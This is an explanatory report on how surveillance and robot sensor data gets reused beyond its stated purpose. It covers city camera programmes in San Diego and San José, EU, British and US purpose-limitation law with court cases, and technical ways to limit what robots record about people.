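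With this second system, unlike the first, the city said openly that it was for police work and voted on it in public. Officials announced that it would help solve violent crimes, but the plate readers could also alert officers to any stolen car. Anyone judging later whether its use had widened would need the full policy, because ordinary car-theft work would look like function creep if compared only with the announcement.

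In December 2025 the police sought approval to keep using 54 technologies, including the plate readers. Police Chief Scott Wahl told the council that the department had worked with the privacy board for months to expand audits, improve public reporting and tighten its sharing rules. The police also said plate readers helped a short-staffed force. Most of the public speakers opposed the readers, many because they feared that federal immigration officers could get the data. Councilmember Raul Campillo replied that the policy protected people's data better than almost anyone in the room did with their own phone. The council approved the readers by 5 votes to 3, Times of San Diego reported.

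Eleven months later the council reversed itself. Several members changed sides around the time it emerged that an officer may have misused the cameras to track a domestic violence victim, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026), a repost of a local television report. Balc (2026) reports in *San Diego shuts off all ALPR, Smart Streetlight cameras* that the council suspended the plate readers and also rejected the camera policy, because it could not separate the two in the contract.

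| Date | Council decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Extend the review deadline to September 2026 | Unanimous |
| August 2023 | Approve police streetlight cameras | 7–2 |
| August 2023 | Approve plate readers | 6–3 |
| December 2025 | Allow continued use of plate readers | 5–3 |
| November 2026 | Suspend plate readers | 7–0 |
| November 2026 | Reject the policy for streetlight cameras | 5–2 |

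By noon the next day, all but two administrators had lost access, a far quicker shutdown than the one in 2020. The city asked Flock to erase the data, except for what police had already saved as evidence. The supplier is to remove the cameras at its own expense.

The council had this opportunity because the ordinance requires a yearly review at which members can cancel or change an authorisation, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The review alone did not bring about the result, since the December 2025 vote had gone the other way, and by the following November members were also responding to the misuse allegation, immigration enforcement and a national campaign against Flock. But the review let members who had changed their minds act before the five-year contract ran out.

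The voting rule can matter as much as the expiry date. In Los Angeles in October 2026, councillors voted 9 to 6 against a trial of plate readers by another company, Axon. The trial went ahead anyway because sending the agreement back to the police commission required ten votes, according to Rainey (2026) in *LA City Council allows LAPD Axon automated license plate reader pilot program*. A purpose statement should therefore require a majority vote in favour before a new use begins.

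### San José's camera cars

San José, 700 kilometres up the coast, tested cameras on city vehicles from December 2023 to July 2024, mostly in one council district. The city named the project the Road Safety Conditions Pilot. Four companies supplied AI software to find potholes, rubbish and parking violations in the footage, and staff checked the results against the video. The figures below come from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

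| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Potholes | 97% |
| Rubbish and debris | 88%, with concern that the software mistook encampments for rubbish |
| Recreational vehicles | 70% |
| Vehicles that people live in | 12.5% |
| Vehicles parked for over 72 hours | Unreliable, because the software lost track of cars that moved slightly |
| Graffiti and encampments | Dropped from the pilot over limited capacity and privacy concerns |

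The pothole figure is a true-positive rate, meaning the software found 97% of the potholes that were there. A road crew cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect. The department calls the other figures accuracy rates without defining them.

Lived-in vehicles, unlike potholes, do not fit the name "road safety" well. City officials explained why they included the vehicles in a 2024 Governing news report, *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps*. Residents made thousands of calls a year about vehicles that looked abandoned, and chief information officer Khaled Tawfik said the city wanted to know which ones were homes so that it could send outreach workers. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where all the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 recreational vehicles.

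Outreach and management can lead to very different visits. During the pilot, the council was drawing up bans on recreational vehicles near schools and new tow-away zones. Todd Langton, who runs a homelessness charity, feared that the cameras would speed up towing, which can leave people without their shelter, documents and medicine. Students at a local high school were pressing for the ban and said that homeless people had broken into school buildings. An outreach worker and a tow-truck driver would start from the same list of addresses, so a testable purpose statement would have to specify who receives the list.

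San José did set some limits. Tawfik said that his department was not sharing information with the police or other local agencies during the pilot, and the companies set their software to ignore faces and number plates. Dropping encampments as a detection target was a stronger step, because it took a sensitive subject out of the project altogether. It was also a change of plan, since officials had been considering tent detection in 2024. It is hard to say how far privacy drove that decision, because the city also lacked capacity, and it could reconsider if its capacity recovers.

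Poor accuracy is an even weaker limit. Software that recognises one lived-in car in eight is of little use for outreach or towing, but an executive at one of the suppliers expected accuracy to improve as the system analysed thousands more images. His company's software looked for signs such as litter on the road or a coffee maker on a dashboard. A city that does not want a list of lived-in cars should rule it out in writing before the software improves.

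In September 2025 San José began a second phase with a $260,000 grant from the Toyota Mobility Foundation, adding bike lanes and pavements and putting cameras on street sweepers. The city's innovation chief, Stephen Caines, explained the expansion in StateScoop's *AI now powers street hazard detection in San Jose, Calif*. He said the city receives roughly 300,000 service requests a year and should be able to find hazards without relying on residents to report them.

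Lived-in vehicles may still be a target. San José's press release for the second phase, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), describes the cameras in the present tense as trained to spot them, but does not include them among the new goals. The federal summary, published three months later, lists graffiti and encampments as the targets the city removed, but not lived-in vehicles. Neither document announces a decision to stop looking for them, so residents have no good reason to assume that the city has stopped. The city could clear this up by stating their status in a published list of current and retired targets.

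## Testing a new use against the law

If San José were in the European Union, the city would have to apply a legal test for reusing personal data before searching its pothole footage for vehicles that people live in. Most of the United States has no such test, so a resident who objects has to find a narrower rule that applies. Britain kept the European test when it left the EU, but since February 2026 organisations there have been able to skip part of it for listed purposes, including crime and tax.

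### The European test in order

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR contains the purpose-limitation rule and requires the stated purposes to be "specified, explicit and legitimate". It bars only incompatible uses, so a different purpose is not automatically unlawful. A data-protection officer who receives a proposal for a new use can take the questions in this order:

1. What purpose did the organisation state? It must have settled this by the time it collected the data, so a purpose written afterwards does not count.
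2. Is the proposed purpose really different? If a robot looks for cracked paving and staff replay its video to map the cracks, the purpose is the same and the test ends here.
3. Have the people in the recording consented to the new use, or does a statute authorise it? The statute must be a necessary and proportionate way to protect an aim listed in Article 23, such as public security, the prosecution of crime or taxation.
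4. Is the new use public-interest archiving, research or statistics? These count as compatible if the organisation applies safeguards for the people in the data.
5. If none of these applies, is the new purpose compatible with the old one? Article 6(4) lists five factors to weigh: the link between the two purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption.
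6. Does the new use meet the rest of the regulation? The organisation must normally tell people about the new purpose before it starts, use no more data than it needs and delete the data afterwards.

Article 6(4) sets no weights for the five factors and no threshold for passing the test, and an organisation may have to consider other factors. Two careful lawyers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same footage.

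### A forgotten copy of customer data

The Court of Justice of the EU, the EU's highest court, explained how to use the factors in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022). After a server failure in April 2018, staff at Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. They fixed the fault but did not delete the copy. In September 2019 an "ethical hacker", who looks for security holes to report them, gained access to the records of about 322,000 people and told the company. Digi deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian data-protection authority fined it 100 million forints, about €248,000.

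Digi argued that its purpose had never changed, because it made the copy to keep its service running for subscribers. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The judges treated the copy as a tool for testing and correcting errors, and said that copying data into a new database is further processing even inside the same company. They then looked for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes and found one, because errors in a customer database can disrupt the service that customers pay for, and customers would expect the company to fix them. The judges saw nothing in the file to suggest that the data was sensitive or that the copying had harmed anyone, but they left the final check to the court in Budapest.

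Digi still had a problem, because it had kept the copy for nearly 18 months. An organisation must delete reused data once the data has served its new purpose. Digi explained that it had simply forgotten, but the judges treated this as irrelevant. Similarly, a robot operator's engineers can probably copy a week of video to find out why a robot keeps getting stuck, but they must delete the copy once they know.

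### Parking fines and rough sleepers

Suppose an EU city runs the pavement-survey robot described earlier, which reports cracks, missing ramps and obstacles. Its stored video also shows number plates and people asleep in doorways. The parking office asks for the video so it can fine drivers who park on the pavement. A few months later, the team that manages public spaces asks for a list of where people sleep. Nobody in the video has consented, and no statute authorises either use.

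| Factor | Fining drivers | Finding rough sleepers |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Fairly close. The robot already reports obstacles, and a car on the pavement is one. But the survey leads to repairs, while a fine punishes somebody. | Weak. A tent may narrow the pavement, but the city does not need to know who sleeps where in order to mend paving. |
| Context | Drivers could not opt out, and the city told them only about a pavement survey. | The same, except that people who live outside cannot go indoors to avoid the robot. |
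| Nature of the data | A plate, a place and a time. If the fine counts as criminal, stricter rules for data on offences may apply. | Faces and belongings, and sometimes signs of illness or disability, which may bring in the stricter rules for health data. |
| Consequences | A fine, perhaps for a driver whose car had broken down. | An offer of a bed, or the loss of a tent, depending on who receives the list. |
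| Safeguards | Blur everything except the plate, have a person check each case and allow appeals. | Hard to provide, because a list that lets an outreach worker find someone lets anyone else who sees it do the same. |

The parking proposal probably fails, because a driver who had read about a pavement survey would not expect it to lead to a penalty. A court could disagree, since the two purposes are linked and a fine is a modest consequence. The list of rough sleepers fails more clearly, even if the team means well. The city could still ask for something smaller, such as a monthly count of people sleeping outside in each district. Using the count to plan shelter beds would fall under the rule for statistics, as long as staff did not use it to make decisions about individuals.

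Consent is little help with bystanders, because the city would have to identify everyone in the video to ask them. Someone who depends on the city for a bed is also hardly free to refuse.

The compatibility test applies to footage that the city already holds for another purpose. For future footage, the city could announce parking enforcement as a second purpose, find a legal basis for it, redo the impact assessment and change its public notices. The parking office would then get most of what it wanted, and residents would have a chance to object. But an operator that declares many purposes at the start will rarely need the test later, which leaves the requirement that each purpose be specific and legitimate as the only check.

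### Dutch tax inspectors and police cameras

Dutch tax inspectors relied on general powers instead of a specific statute when they checked employees' mileage logs against number-plate records from police cameras on main roads. Employees who drive a company car no more than 500 kilometres a year for private trips avoid extra income tax, and must keep a log to prove it. In January 2011 the heads of the tax service and the national police signed an agreement that allowed the checks. In one case, the inspectors sent a man a tax bill after cameras had recorded his car once in 2010 and several times in 2011, on days when he had logged it as elsewhere or not in use.

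An appeal court in Den Bosch accepted in 2015 that the tax office's use of police camera footage was an intrusion, but thought that inspectors could justify it as the most efficient way to check a very large number of drivers, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office can use police camera footage* (2015). The Supreme Court's adviser also recommended rejecting the man's appeal.

The Supreme Court disagreed on 24 February 2017. *Naheffingsaanslagen op grond van Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (Barkhuysen and van Emmerik, 2018) explains that the judges objected to the systematic recording of cars in many places, and to the tax office keeping the records for years to see how each car had moved over a year. They did not object to one or a few sightings of a car on a public road. Inspectors immediately deleted records they did not need, but in principle kept the others for seven years. The judges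 said that quick deletion reduced the number of people affected but made no difference to those whose records were kept.

Such an intrusion needed a published statute from which citizens could tell what data officials might collect, for which task and on what conditions. The tax office pointed to its general duty to levy taxes, and the appeal judges had relied on the office's power to demand information from other public bodies. Neither was precise enough, so the inspectors could not use the camera records as evidence. The Supreme Court sent two of the three cases back to lower courts to decide again without the camera records. It decided the third itself because the tax bill had no other basis.

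The ruling quickly led staff to destroy the central file. The state secretary for finance reported in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2017), a letter to parliament, that they had finished on 4 May 2017. He could not rule out that some images remained in individual taxpayers' files, and said that these would not be easy to remove. He also said that officials were working out how best to give the company-car checks a legal basis.

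In September 2018 the Dutch government announced plans for a law that would let the tax office use about 800 cameras to check who had paid road tax, which it expected to raise €10 million a year. The privacy regulator approved, saying the tax office had been very clear about why it needed the images. Camera checks on company cars were still illegal, though a spokesperson said the tax office was studying the use of cameras to follow drivers of leased cars, according to DutchNews.nl's *Big brother is watching your car* (2018).

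One Dutch commentator called the ruling a Pyrrhic victory because he expected a new statute to change very little. Barkhuysen and van Emmerik replied that a statute could set precise safeguards. The 2018 plan partly supports both views, since the cameras returned, but for a different and narrower check. The ruling rested on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights and the Dutch constitution, and came more than a year before the GDPR took effect. It also concerned a public authority, so a private company that reused its own footage would not necessarily need a statute.

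### The separate rules for police

When police or prosecutors process data to deal with crime, they follow a different EU law, Directive 2016/680 (Bonetto, 2023, *The judgment of the CJEU in Inspektor*). The directive also has a purpose rule, but police do not weigh the five factors. They may reuse data from one criminal matter for another if the law authorises them and the reuse is necessary and proportionate. In *Inspektor* (2022), prosecutors gathered data about a man they then regarded as a victim, and later used it to prosecute him. The Court of Justice held that this was a change of purpose, so those conditions applied.

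If the pavement robot films a robbery, both laws apply. The city hands over the video under the GDPR, usually because a national statute requires or allows it, and the police then use it under the directive. It can be hard to tell which law applies to minor offences. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that traffic offences that bring penalty points can count as criminal even if they are administrative under national law.

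Courts sometimes also want data for non-criminal disputes. The case note *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a Swedish civil case in which one party sought a staff register kept for tax inspections. The Court of Justice treated handing it over as a change of purpose, which needs a basis in national law and must be necessary and proportionate. A customer who disputes a bill for labour could similarly ask a site manager for robot video.

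### Britain's list of compatible uses

Section 71 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) changed Britain's version of the test. The section took effect on 5 February 2026 under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026). The five factors remain almost unchanged in a new Article 8A. The main addition is a list of uses that an organisation may treat as compatible without weighing the factors.

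The list is in Annex 2 of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It covers public security, emergencies, crime, protecting someone's vital interests, safeguarding vulnerable people, taxation and legal obligations. It also covers some disclosures to archives and to bodies that need the data for a public task. Ministers can add a use they consider necessary for an important public objective if both Houses of Parliament approve the addition.

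A reuse of data for a purpose listed in annex 2 must still be a targeted and proportionate way to achieve that purpose, according to *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?* by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator. An organisation cannot rely on the list if it could reasonably get the same result by a less intrusive method. If it originally collected the data by consent, it can use the list only where it cannot reasonably be expected to ask for consent again.

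The organisation also needs a lawful basis for the new use, according to ICO's *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*. A lawful basis is a ground, such as a contract or a public task, on which data-protection law allows the processing of personal data. The British text is stricter on this point than the EU regulation, which states in an explanatory paragraph that a compatible use needs no separate legal basis.

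Councils in most of England and Wales treat ordinary parking violations as civil matters, so the crime condition would not cover using the robot's footage to enforce them, although it could cover an offence such as wilful obstruction of the highway. The tax condition extends to "an imposition of a similar nature", but it is doubtful that a parking penalty qualifies. The parking office would probably have to go back to the five factors.

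The safeguarding condition gives the request about rough sleepers a better chance than it had in the EU example. An adult is "at risk" if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, face neglect or harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Only some rough sleepers would meet this definition. The ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition* adds that the condition can protect a group with a common characteristic, such as serious health conditions. An outreach team might therefore get some locations if it could show that searching on foot would not be enough. A team that wanted to move people on could not use this condition.

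The list includes the bodies that have often received data through function creep, above all police and tax offices. Under the British text, the Dutch inspectors could have satisfied the compatibility rule by showing that the camera records were necessary to collect a tax. They would still have needed a lawful basis, and a British court would still have had to consider the right to private life. The ICO's *Crime compatibility condition* justifies the crime condition on the grounds that organisations sometimes hold useful evidence they never expected to share, and that using it can protect people from harm. A shop whose delivery robot films a stabbing should not need to weigh five factors before it calls the police.

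### What may change in the EU

As of December 2026, the EU's original rules on purpose and compatibility are still in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would change parts of the GDPR and the newer Data Act. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Like the February draft, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and any part of the text can still change until Parliament and the Council agree, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

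The most relevant change for footage is a new article on AI. Under the member states' version, an organisation could use personal data to develop and run AI systems without consent, on the basis of its "legitimate interest". Many developers already rely on this ground, but its use for training is disputed. The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, criticises the member states in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* for retreating from simplification.

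A legitimate interest supplies a legal basis but does not settle whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose. The Digi judges stressed that an organisation must satisfy all the principles in Article 5 at once. On its face, the new article would therefore not be enough to let a supplier train a model on a city's pavement footage, because the supplier would still have to comply with the purpose rule. The Commission's original proposal went further for research, which would count as compatible without applying the five factors, even if it also served a commercial interest. If that part survives, suppliers will have a strong reason to describe product development as research.

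### The Data Act's contract rule

The GDPR does not protect data about things, such as a robot's battery temperature or the slope of a pavement. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives some protection to such data from connected products. Under Article 4, the company that holds a product's data may use the non-personal part only under a contract with the user, meaning whoever owns or rents the product. It may share that data with others only to fulfil the contract.

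With the pavement robot, the city is the user and the supplier usually holds the data. A supplier that wants to sell the slope measurements to a mapping company needs the city's agreement. This gives the city some control over a kind of function creep that data-protection law does not cover, but only if the city reads the contract. A clause that allows "any lawful business purpose" would give away most of that control.

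Bystanders have no say in this contract, and it cannot reduce their rights, because the GDPR prevails wherever the data is personal. How the Data Act applies to video is less clear, since its preamble excludes some recorded content. A city that cares about the video should therefore cover it expressly in the contract. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the Omnibus would amend the Data Act too.

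### The American patchwork

The United States has no general rule against using data for a new purpose. The closest federal equivalent is the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets a federal agency make a "routine" disclosure of a person's record without consent only if the purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the record. The act does not cover cities, counties or most companies, so it did not apply in the Sonoma and San Diego cases.

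For companies, the main federal tool is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act when a company promises to use data in one way and then uses it in another. Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people had supplied these details. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty and to stop profiting from data it had obtained deceptively.

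The FTC could seek that penalty because Twitter was already under a 2011 order for earlier security failings. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, though it can demand changes and deletion. Its power depends heavily on what the company said. A delivery firm that sells its video takes a greater legal risk if it promised to use the video "only for navigation" than if it reserved the right to use it "to improve our business." The FTC can also call a practice unfair when the company made no promise, but it must then show substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

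California comes closer to the European approach. Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business may use personal information only as reasonably necessary and proportionate for the purpose it was collected for, or for another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under state regulations, this depends on what an ordinary person would reasonably expect. The business must consider its relationship with the person, the type of information, how it obtained the information, how clearly it explained the use, and whether the person could tell that other companies were involved. If a use fails this test, the business needs the person's consent.

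The regulations give examples of strong and weak links. Using a customer's data to repair errors in a service the customer requested is a strong link, which is close to the reasoning in Digi. Using data from a cloud storage service to develop an unrelated facial recognition product is a weak one. The rule protects California residents whether or not they are customers, so it can help bystanders. But it binds only larger businesses and those that trade heavily in data, including large robotaxi companies. It does not bind government agencies, so it does not cover Sonoma's inspectors.

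California's attorney general has enforced the purpose rule in court. In July 2025 the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million, partly over claims that it had shared with advertisers the titles of articles its visitors read. A title about living with a newly diagnosed disease could suggest that the reader had it. The attorney general argued that readers would not expect this use. The case settled, so no judge ruled on how far the reasonable-expectations rule extends. Residents cannot sue under the state's privacy law themselves, except over certain data breaches.

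In Illinois, by contrast, residents can sue. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, eye scans and scans of face or hand geometry. Before a company collects any of these, it must:

- tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what specific purpose and for how long
- get a written release from the person
- publish a policy for destroying the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first

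Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company may not sell biometric data, and may disclose it only with consent or in a few other cases, such as under a warrant. Each person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method, after companies warned that total damages could be ruinous.

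Facebook used software to scan the faces in users' photographs and suggest names for them. Illinois users sued under the state's biometric privacy law because Facebook had not asked for their written consent, and in 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement. The law expressly excludes photographs, and the case concerned the face templates that the software had made from them. An operator whose robot records ordinary video in Chicago may therefore be outside the law until somebody runs face-matching software on the recordings.

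The Illinois law exempts state and local government, and contractors while they work for a government. If a city hired a company to run face recognition on its pavement video, residents probably could not sue the city or the company under this law, but they could sue a restaurant chain whose delivery robots did the same thing.

US government bodies must obey the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's phone location records from a phone company. In 2021, a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to aerial surveillance in Baltimore. Police there had used planes to photograph most of the city by day, kept the images for 45 days and could follow people's movements. By 8 votes to 7, the judges held that looking through this record was a search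 that required a warrant. The city had already ended the programme.

These rulings help against long-term tracking, but much less against a single recording put to a new use. American judges usually ask whether officials carried out a search, and rarely whether the records still serve their original purpose. Even people who win on the search question may gain little. In a 2024 case, a Michigan township had hired a drone operator to photograph a couple's land for a zoning dispute. The state's Supreme Court held that the township could use the photographs in its civil case even if the flights had been unconstitutional. The Dutch drivers, by contrast, got the camera records thrown out.

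### Whether the rule blocks useful reuse

Critics of purpose limitation argue that nobody can list in advance every use that data might have. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argued in *Incompatible* (2017) that large-scale data analysis often finds value in uses that neither the organisation nor the people concerned had imagined when the organisation collected the data. On this view, tying data to its first purpose wastes information and favours companies that are good at writing long privacy notices. The Dutch appeal court's point about efficiency is a practical version of the same argument.

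Supporters reply that the rule is much more flexible than this suggests. Digi could copy its customers' data without asking anyone, research and statistics have a separate legal route, and legislators can authorise a use that fails the test. Robin Berjon makes a wider economic argument in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*. He says good regulation is a precondition of European competitiveness, because people and businesses invest where they can depend on the protections. He is writing about data rules as a whole, so his argument supports the purpose rule only indirectly.

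For data-gathering robots, much depends on whether the new use needs to identify anyone. An app that guides blind pedestrians could use the positions of obstacles from the pavement survey, which the city could publish without any faces or number plates. Much useful reuse is like this, and the purpose rule hardly affects it. The rule does restrict fining, tracing or marketing to particular people, and it seems reasonable to make the operator ask the public or the legislature before doing those things.

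The harder cases are new uses that are urgent and benevolent. Suppose a man with dementia goes missing and the pavement robot may have filmed him. An EU city could very probably justify searching the video, since the consequences for him are good and the GDPR allows processing to protect someone's life. But a nervous official with five unweighted factors to consider might lose an hour asking a lawyer. Britain's list avoids that delay, and it would be easier to defend if it covered emergencies and vulnerable people but not tax.

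## Limiting what the machine records about people

Staff can search the pavement robot's video for a missing man only if the robot has kept recognisable pictures of everybody it passed. The same pictures would let the city fine drivers or list rough sleepers. If the robot never records faces, nobody has to decide later whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, but staff can't use the video to find the missing man. Operators face this choice for every sensor, and it is easiest to make before they buy the machine.

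### What each sensor gives away

In *Drones and Robots*, the EFF expects police to seek access to the data that autonomous machines collect as they move around. The table separates the data a machine needs for its task from the data it collects incidentally.

| Sensor | What the task needs | What it also reveals | Cheapest way to remove the surplus | Who could undo this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Kerbs, cracks, obstacles | Faces, number plates, clothing, who walks with whom | Aim it at the ground, or lower the resolution | Anyone who can turn the bracket or change the settings |
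| Thermal camera | People in the dark, overheating machinery | Body outline and way of walking | Save a position or a temperature and delete the image | The supplier, through a software update |
| LiDAR (measures distance with laser pulses) | Shape and distance of obstacles | Body shape and way of walking | Keep the map and delete everything that moved | An engineer with access to the raw scans |
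| Microphone | Sirens, spoken commands, gas leaks | Conversations and voices | Leave it out | Somebody who opens the machine and fits one |
| Radio receiver | An internet connection, sometimes a position | Which phones are nearby, and unprotected messages | Ignore every device except the robot's own base station | The supplier, through a software update |

Resolution is the easiest camera limit to calculate. A face in the picture is about *f* × *w* / *z* pixels wide, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *w* is the width of the face (about 16 cm) and *z* is its distance from the camera. With *f* = 1,000, a face two metres away is 80 pixels wide. If the city cuts the resolution to a quarter in each direction, *f* falls to 250 and the face to 20 pixels. *Training-Free Anonymization of Driving Data with Promptable Segmentation and 3D Human Mesh* (Buettner, Azer and Flohr, 2026) cites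 research in which people could no longer recognise strangers at about this size, but warns that a friend or a computer might still recognise the person.

The coarse picture is good enough for steering, because a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is still more than 200 pixels high. But a 2 cm crack shrinks from 10 pixels to two or three, too few to measure reliably. The city could fit a coarse camera facing forward and a sharp one aimed at the ground, which would record little of passers-by except their shoes. A cheap low-resolution sensor in the forward camera would be a firmer limit than a software setting, which an administrator could change remotely.

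Restricting a robot's routes and hours also limits what it records about people. A robot that stays off the street outside a clinic does not film patients coming and going. Surveying at dawn avoids most pedestrians, but people sleeping in doorways then make up a larger share of those filmed. A fleet manager can change a route in a minute, so someone else needs to check a log of the robot's trips.

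A microphone is usually the easiest sensor to do without. A robot that detects gas leaks by sound in an industrial plant can use an ultrasonic microphone with a hardware filter that removes speech. Operators sometimes keep a microphone so that remote staff can talk to people around a stuck robot, but a button that opens the line only while somebody presses it would be enough for that.

### Recognising people without their faces

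Suppliers and researchers often recommend LiDAR, thermal cameras and radar as more private than video. Todt, Dissert and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGait*, tested this by recording 199 people with eight kinds of sensor at once as they walked through a laboratory. They trained recognition software on most of each person's walks from one session, then used it to identify who was walking in the rest. For every sensor except radar, the best software was right more than 99% of the time. For radar, it was right more than 80% of the time.

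The software was much less accurate at recognising people across sessions held weeks or months apart. Only 64 participants came back, and no combination of sensor and software exceeded 80% accuracy. Thermal cameras, depth cameras and LiDAR still identified people correctly more often than not, and depth cameras often beat ordinary video by more than ten percentage points. Radar and Wi-Fi sensing did little better than guessing. On this evidence, a robot could follow someone for a few hours without a camera but would have difficulty recognising them months later. The participants were mostly students, walked one at a time and avoided loose clothing, so recognition would probably be harder on a crowded street.

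LiDAR identifies people much less accurately at a distance, because the laser points spread out. For *Walking Further*, Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fitted a mobile robot with a camera and a LiDAR and recorded 101 people at 10 to 50 metres. Their software had to match each walker in a test group of 51 to recordings made at 10 metres by day. With both sensors, it was right 74.4% of the time at 50 metres by day and 17.1% at night. The best software that used raw LiDAR alone was right 32.1% of the time at 20 metres and 12.6% at 50. It had scored 92.7% on another dataset, recorded at 8 to 12 metres.

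A slow robot can discard distant laser points to protect people across the road, with almost no drawback. This doesn't protect people it passes on the pavement. To protect them, it can use each scan to steer and then delete everything except the parts that stay still.

A LiDAR recording of a person can also be matched to video taken by someone else. *Text-guided Feature Disentanglement for Cross-modal Gait Recognition* (2026) reports that a 2024 method, given a camera recording of a walker, picked the right LiDAR recording 55.1% of the time on a dataset of 1,050 people. A shop with a camera on its door might be able to find its customers in a delivery firm's LiDAR scans. The 55.1% figure is a laboratory result and doesn't show that shops do this, but it undermines the claim that a LiDAR file is anonymous because it shows people only as clouds of dots.

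### Radio receivers and the Street View cars

A patrol robot's wireless receiver can become a tool for tracking people. In 2018 the Californian city of Huntington Park agreed to lease a robot from the company Knightscope for $240,000 over three years. According to *What the Watchbot Sees*, the robot had face recognition, a number-plate reader and thermal imaging, and picked up signals from nearby wireless devices. A company slideshow explained how to use a device's MAC address, a hardware identifier, to track the person carrying it. Many newer phones change this address regularly, which makes such tracking harder but not impossible.

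From 2007, Google's Street View cars photographed streets for its maps and also detected Wi-Fi networks. Google wanted each network's name and hardware address, because a phone can work out its position from nearby networks. The cars also stored fragments of what people sent over unencrypted networks, including emails and passwords. In April 2010 Google denied collecting such content. In May, after Hamburg's data-protection authority asked to inspect the data, Google admitted it had done so in more than 30 countries.

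Google called this a mistake. The US Federal Communications Commission reported in 2012 that an engineer had written the software to store the content on purpose and had described it in a design document he shared with colleagues. The document included a note to discuss privacy with a company lawyer, but that discussion never took place. The commission fined Google $25,000 for obstructing its investigation but did not find that the collection had broken the law. In 2013 Google paid $7 million to settle with 38 states and the District of Columbia.

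The mapping needed only an identifier and a location, so the cars could have discarded all other data before writing to disk. Anyone who drove a car or looked at its cameras would have seen nothing wrong. An operator can check for unneeded data by opening a sample of stored files from every sensor and asking the supplier to explain each field.

### What blurring misses

Most operators want to keep the images they collect but remove the people from them. If a fleet of delivery robots records 500,000 face appearances a day, counting one each time a person passes a robot, a tool that blurs 99% of them leaves 5,000 unblurred every day, or about 1.8 million a year.

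Recent tools score below 99% on street footage. Buettner and colleagues marked 349 faces and 610 number plates by hand in recordings from a car and a small vehicle on a bicycle lane. They counted a face or plate as protected if the tool blurred or covered at least 80% of the marked area. The last column applies each face rate to the fleet.

| Tool, at its default settings | Faces protected | Plates protected | Faces missed per 500,000 |
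|---|---|---|---|
| FM-ANONYMIZE (their own) | 97.1% | 93.4% | 14,500 |
| deface | 96.6% | Faces only | 17,000 |
| UrbanAnonymizer | 93.7% | 73.0% | 31,500 |
| EgoBlur | 42.7% | 40.7% | 286,500 |
| Autoware anonymizer | 10.6% | 34.9% | 447,000 |

The researchers had tuned their tool on these recordings, which gave it an advantage, but it also protected 97.8% of faces on a public dataset they had kept aside. EgoBlur's makers designed it for video from smart glasses, and a looser setting raised its score to 59.9%. The same product can evidently do well in one environment and badly in another, so a city should test it on its own streets.

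Some misses are more serious than others. Of the 80 faces that FM-ANONYMIZE missed on the public dataset, 58 were ones it estimated to be under 8 pixels wide, which it skips deliberately. When the researchers removed that rule, the tool missed 37 fewer faces but blurred 28,199 more things that were not faces. *RoboCap-10k* (2026), a collection of workplace video for training robots, involves the same trade-off, because a false alarm often hides the hands or tools the video is meant to show. Its specially trained detector found 69.8% of the smallest faces, 24 to 32 pixels across, while a standard detector found at most 6.5%.

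Missed faces add up in video, because a person who walks past a robot appears in perhaps 30 frames and one unblurred frame is enough to recognise her. If the tool missed 1% of frames at random, about 26% of passers-by, or 130,000 people a day, would have at least one unblurred frame. If it missed the same 1% of people in every frame, the figure would be 5,000. The real figure falls somewhere between, because a face that is hard to find in one frame is usually hard to find in the next. *RoboCap-10k* reduces the problem by following each face through the video and blurring it in the frames on either side of a detection. A buyer should ask whether a supplier's 99% detection rate refers to frames or to people.

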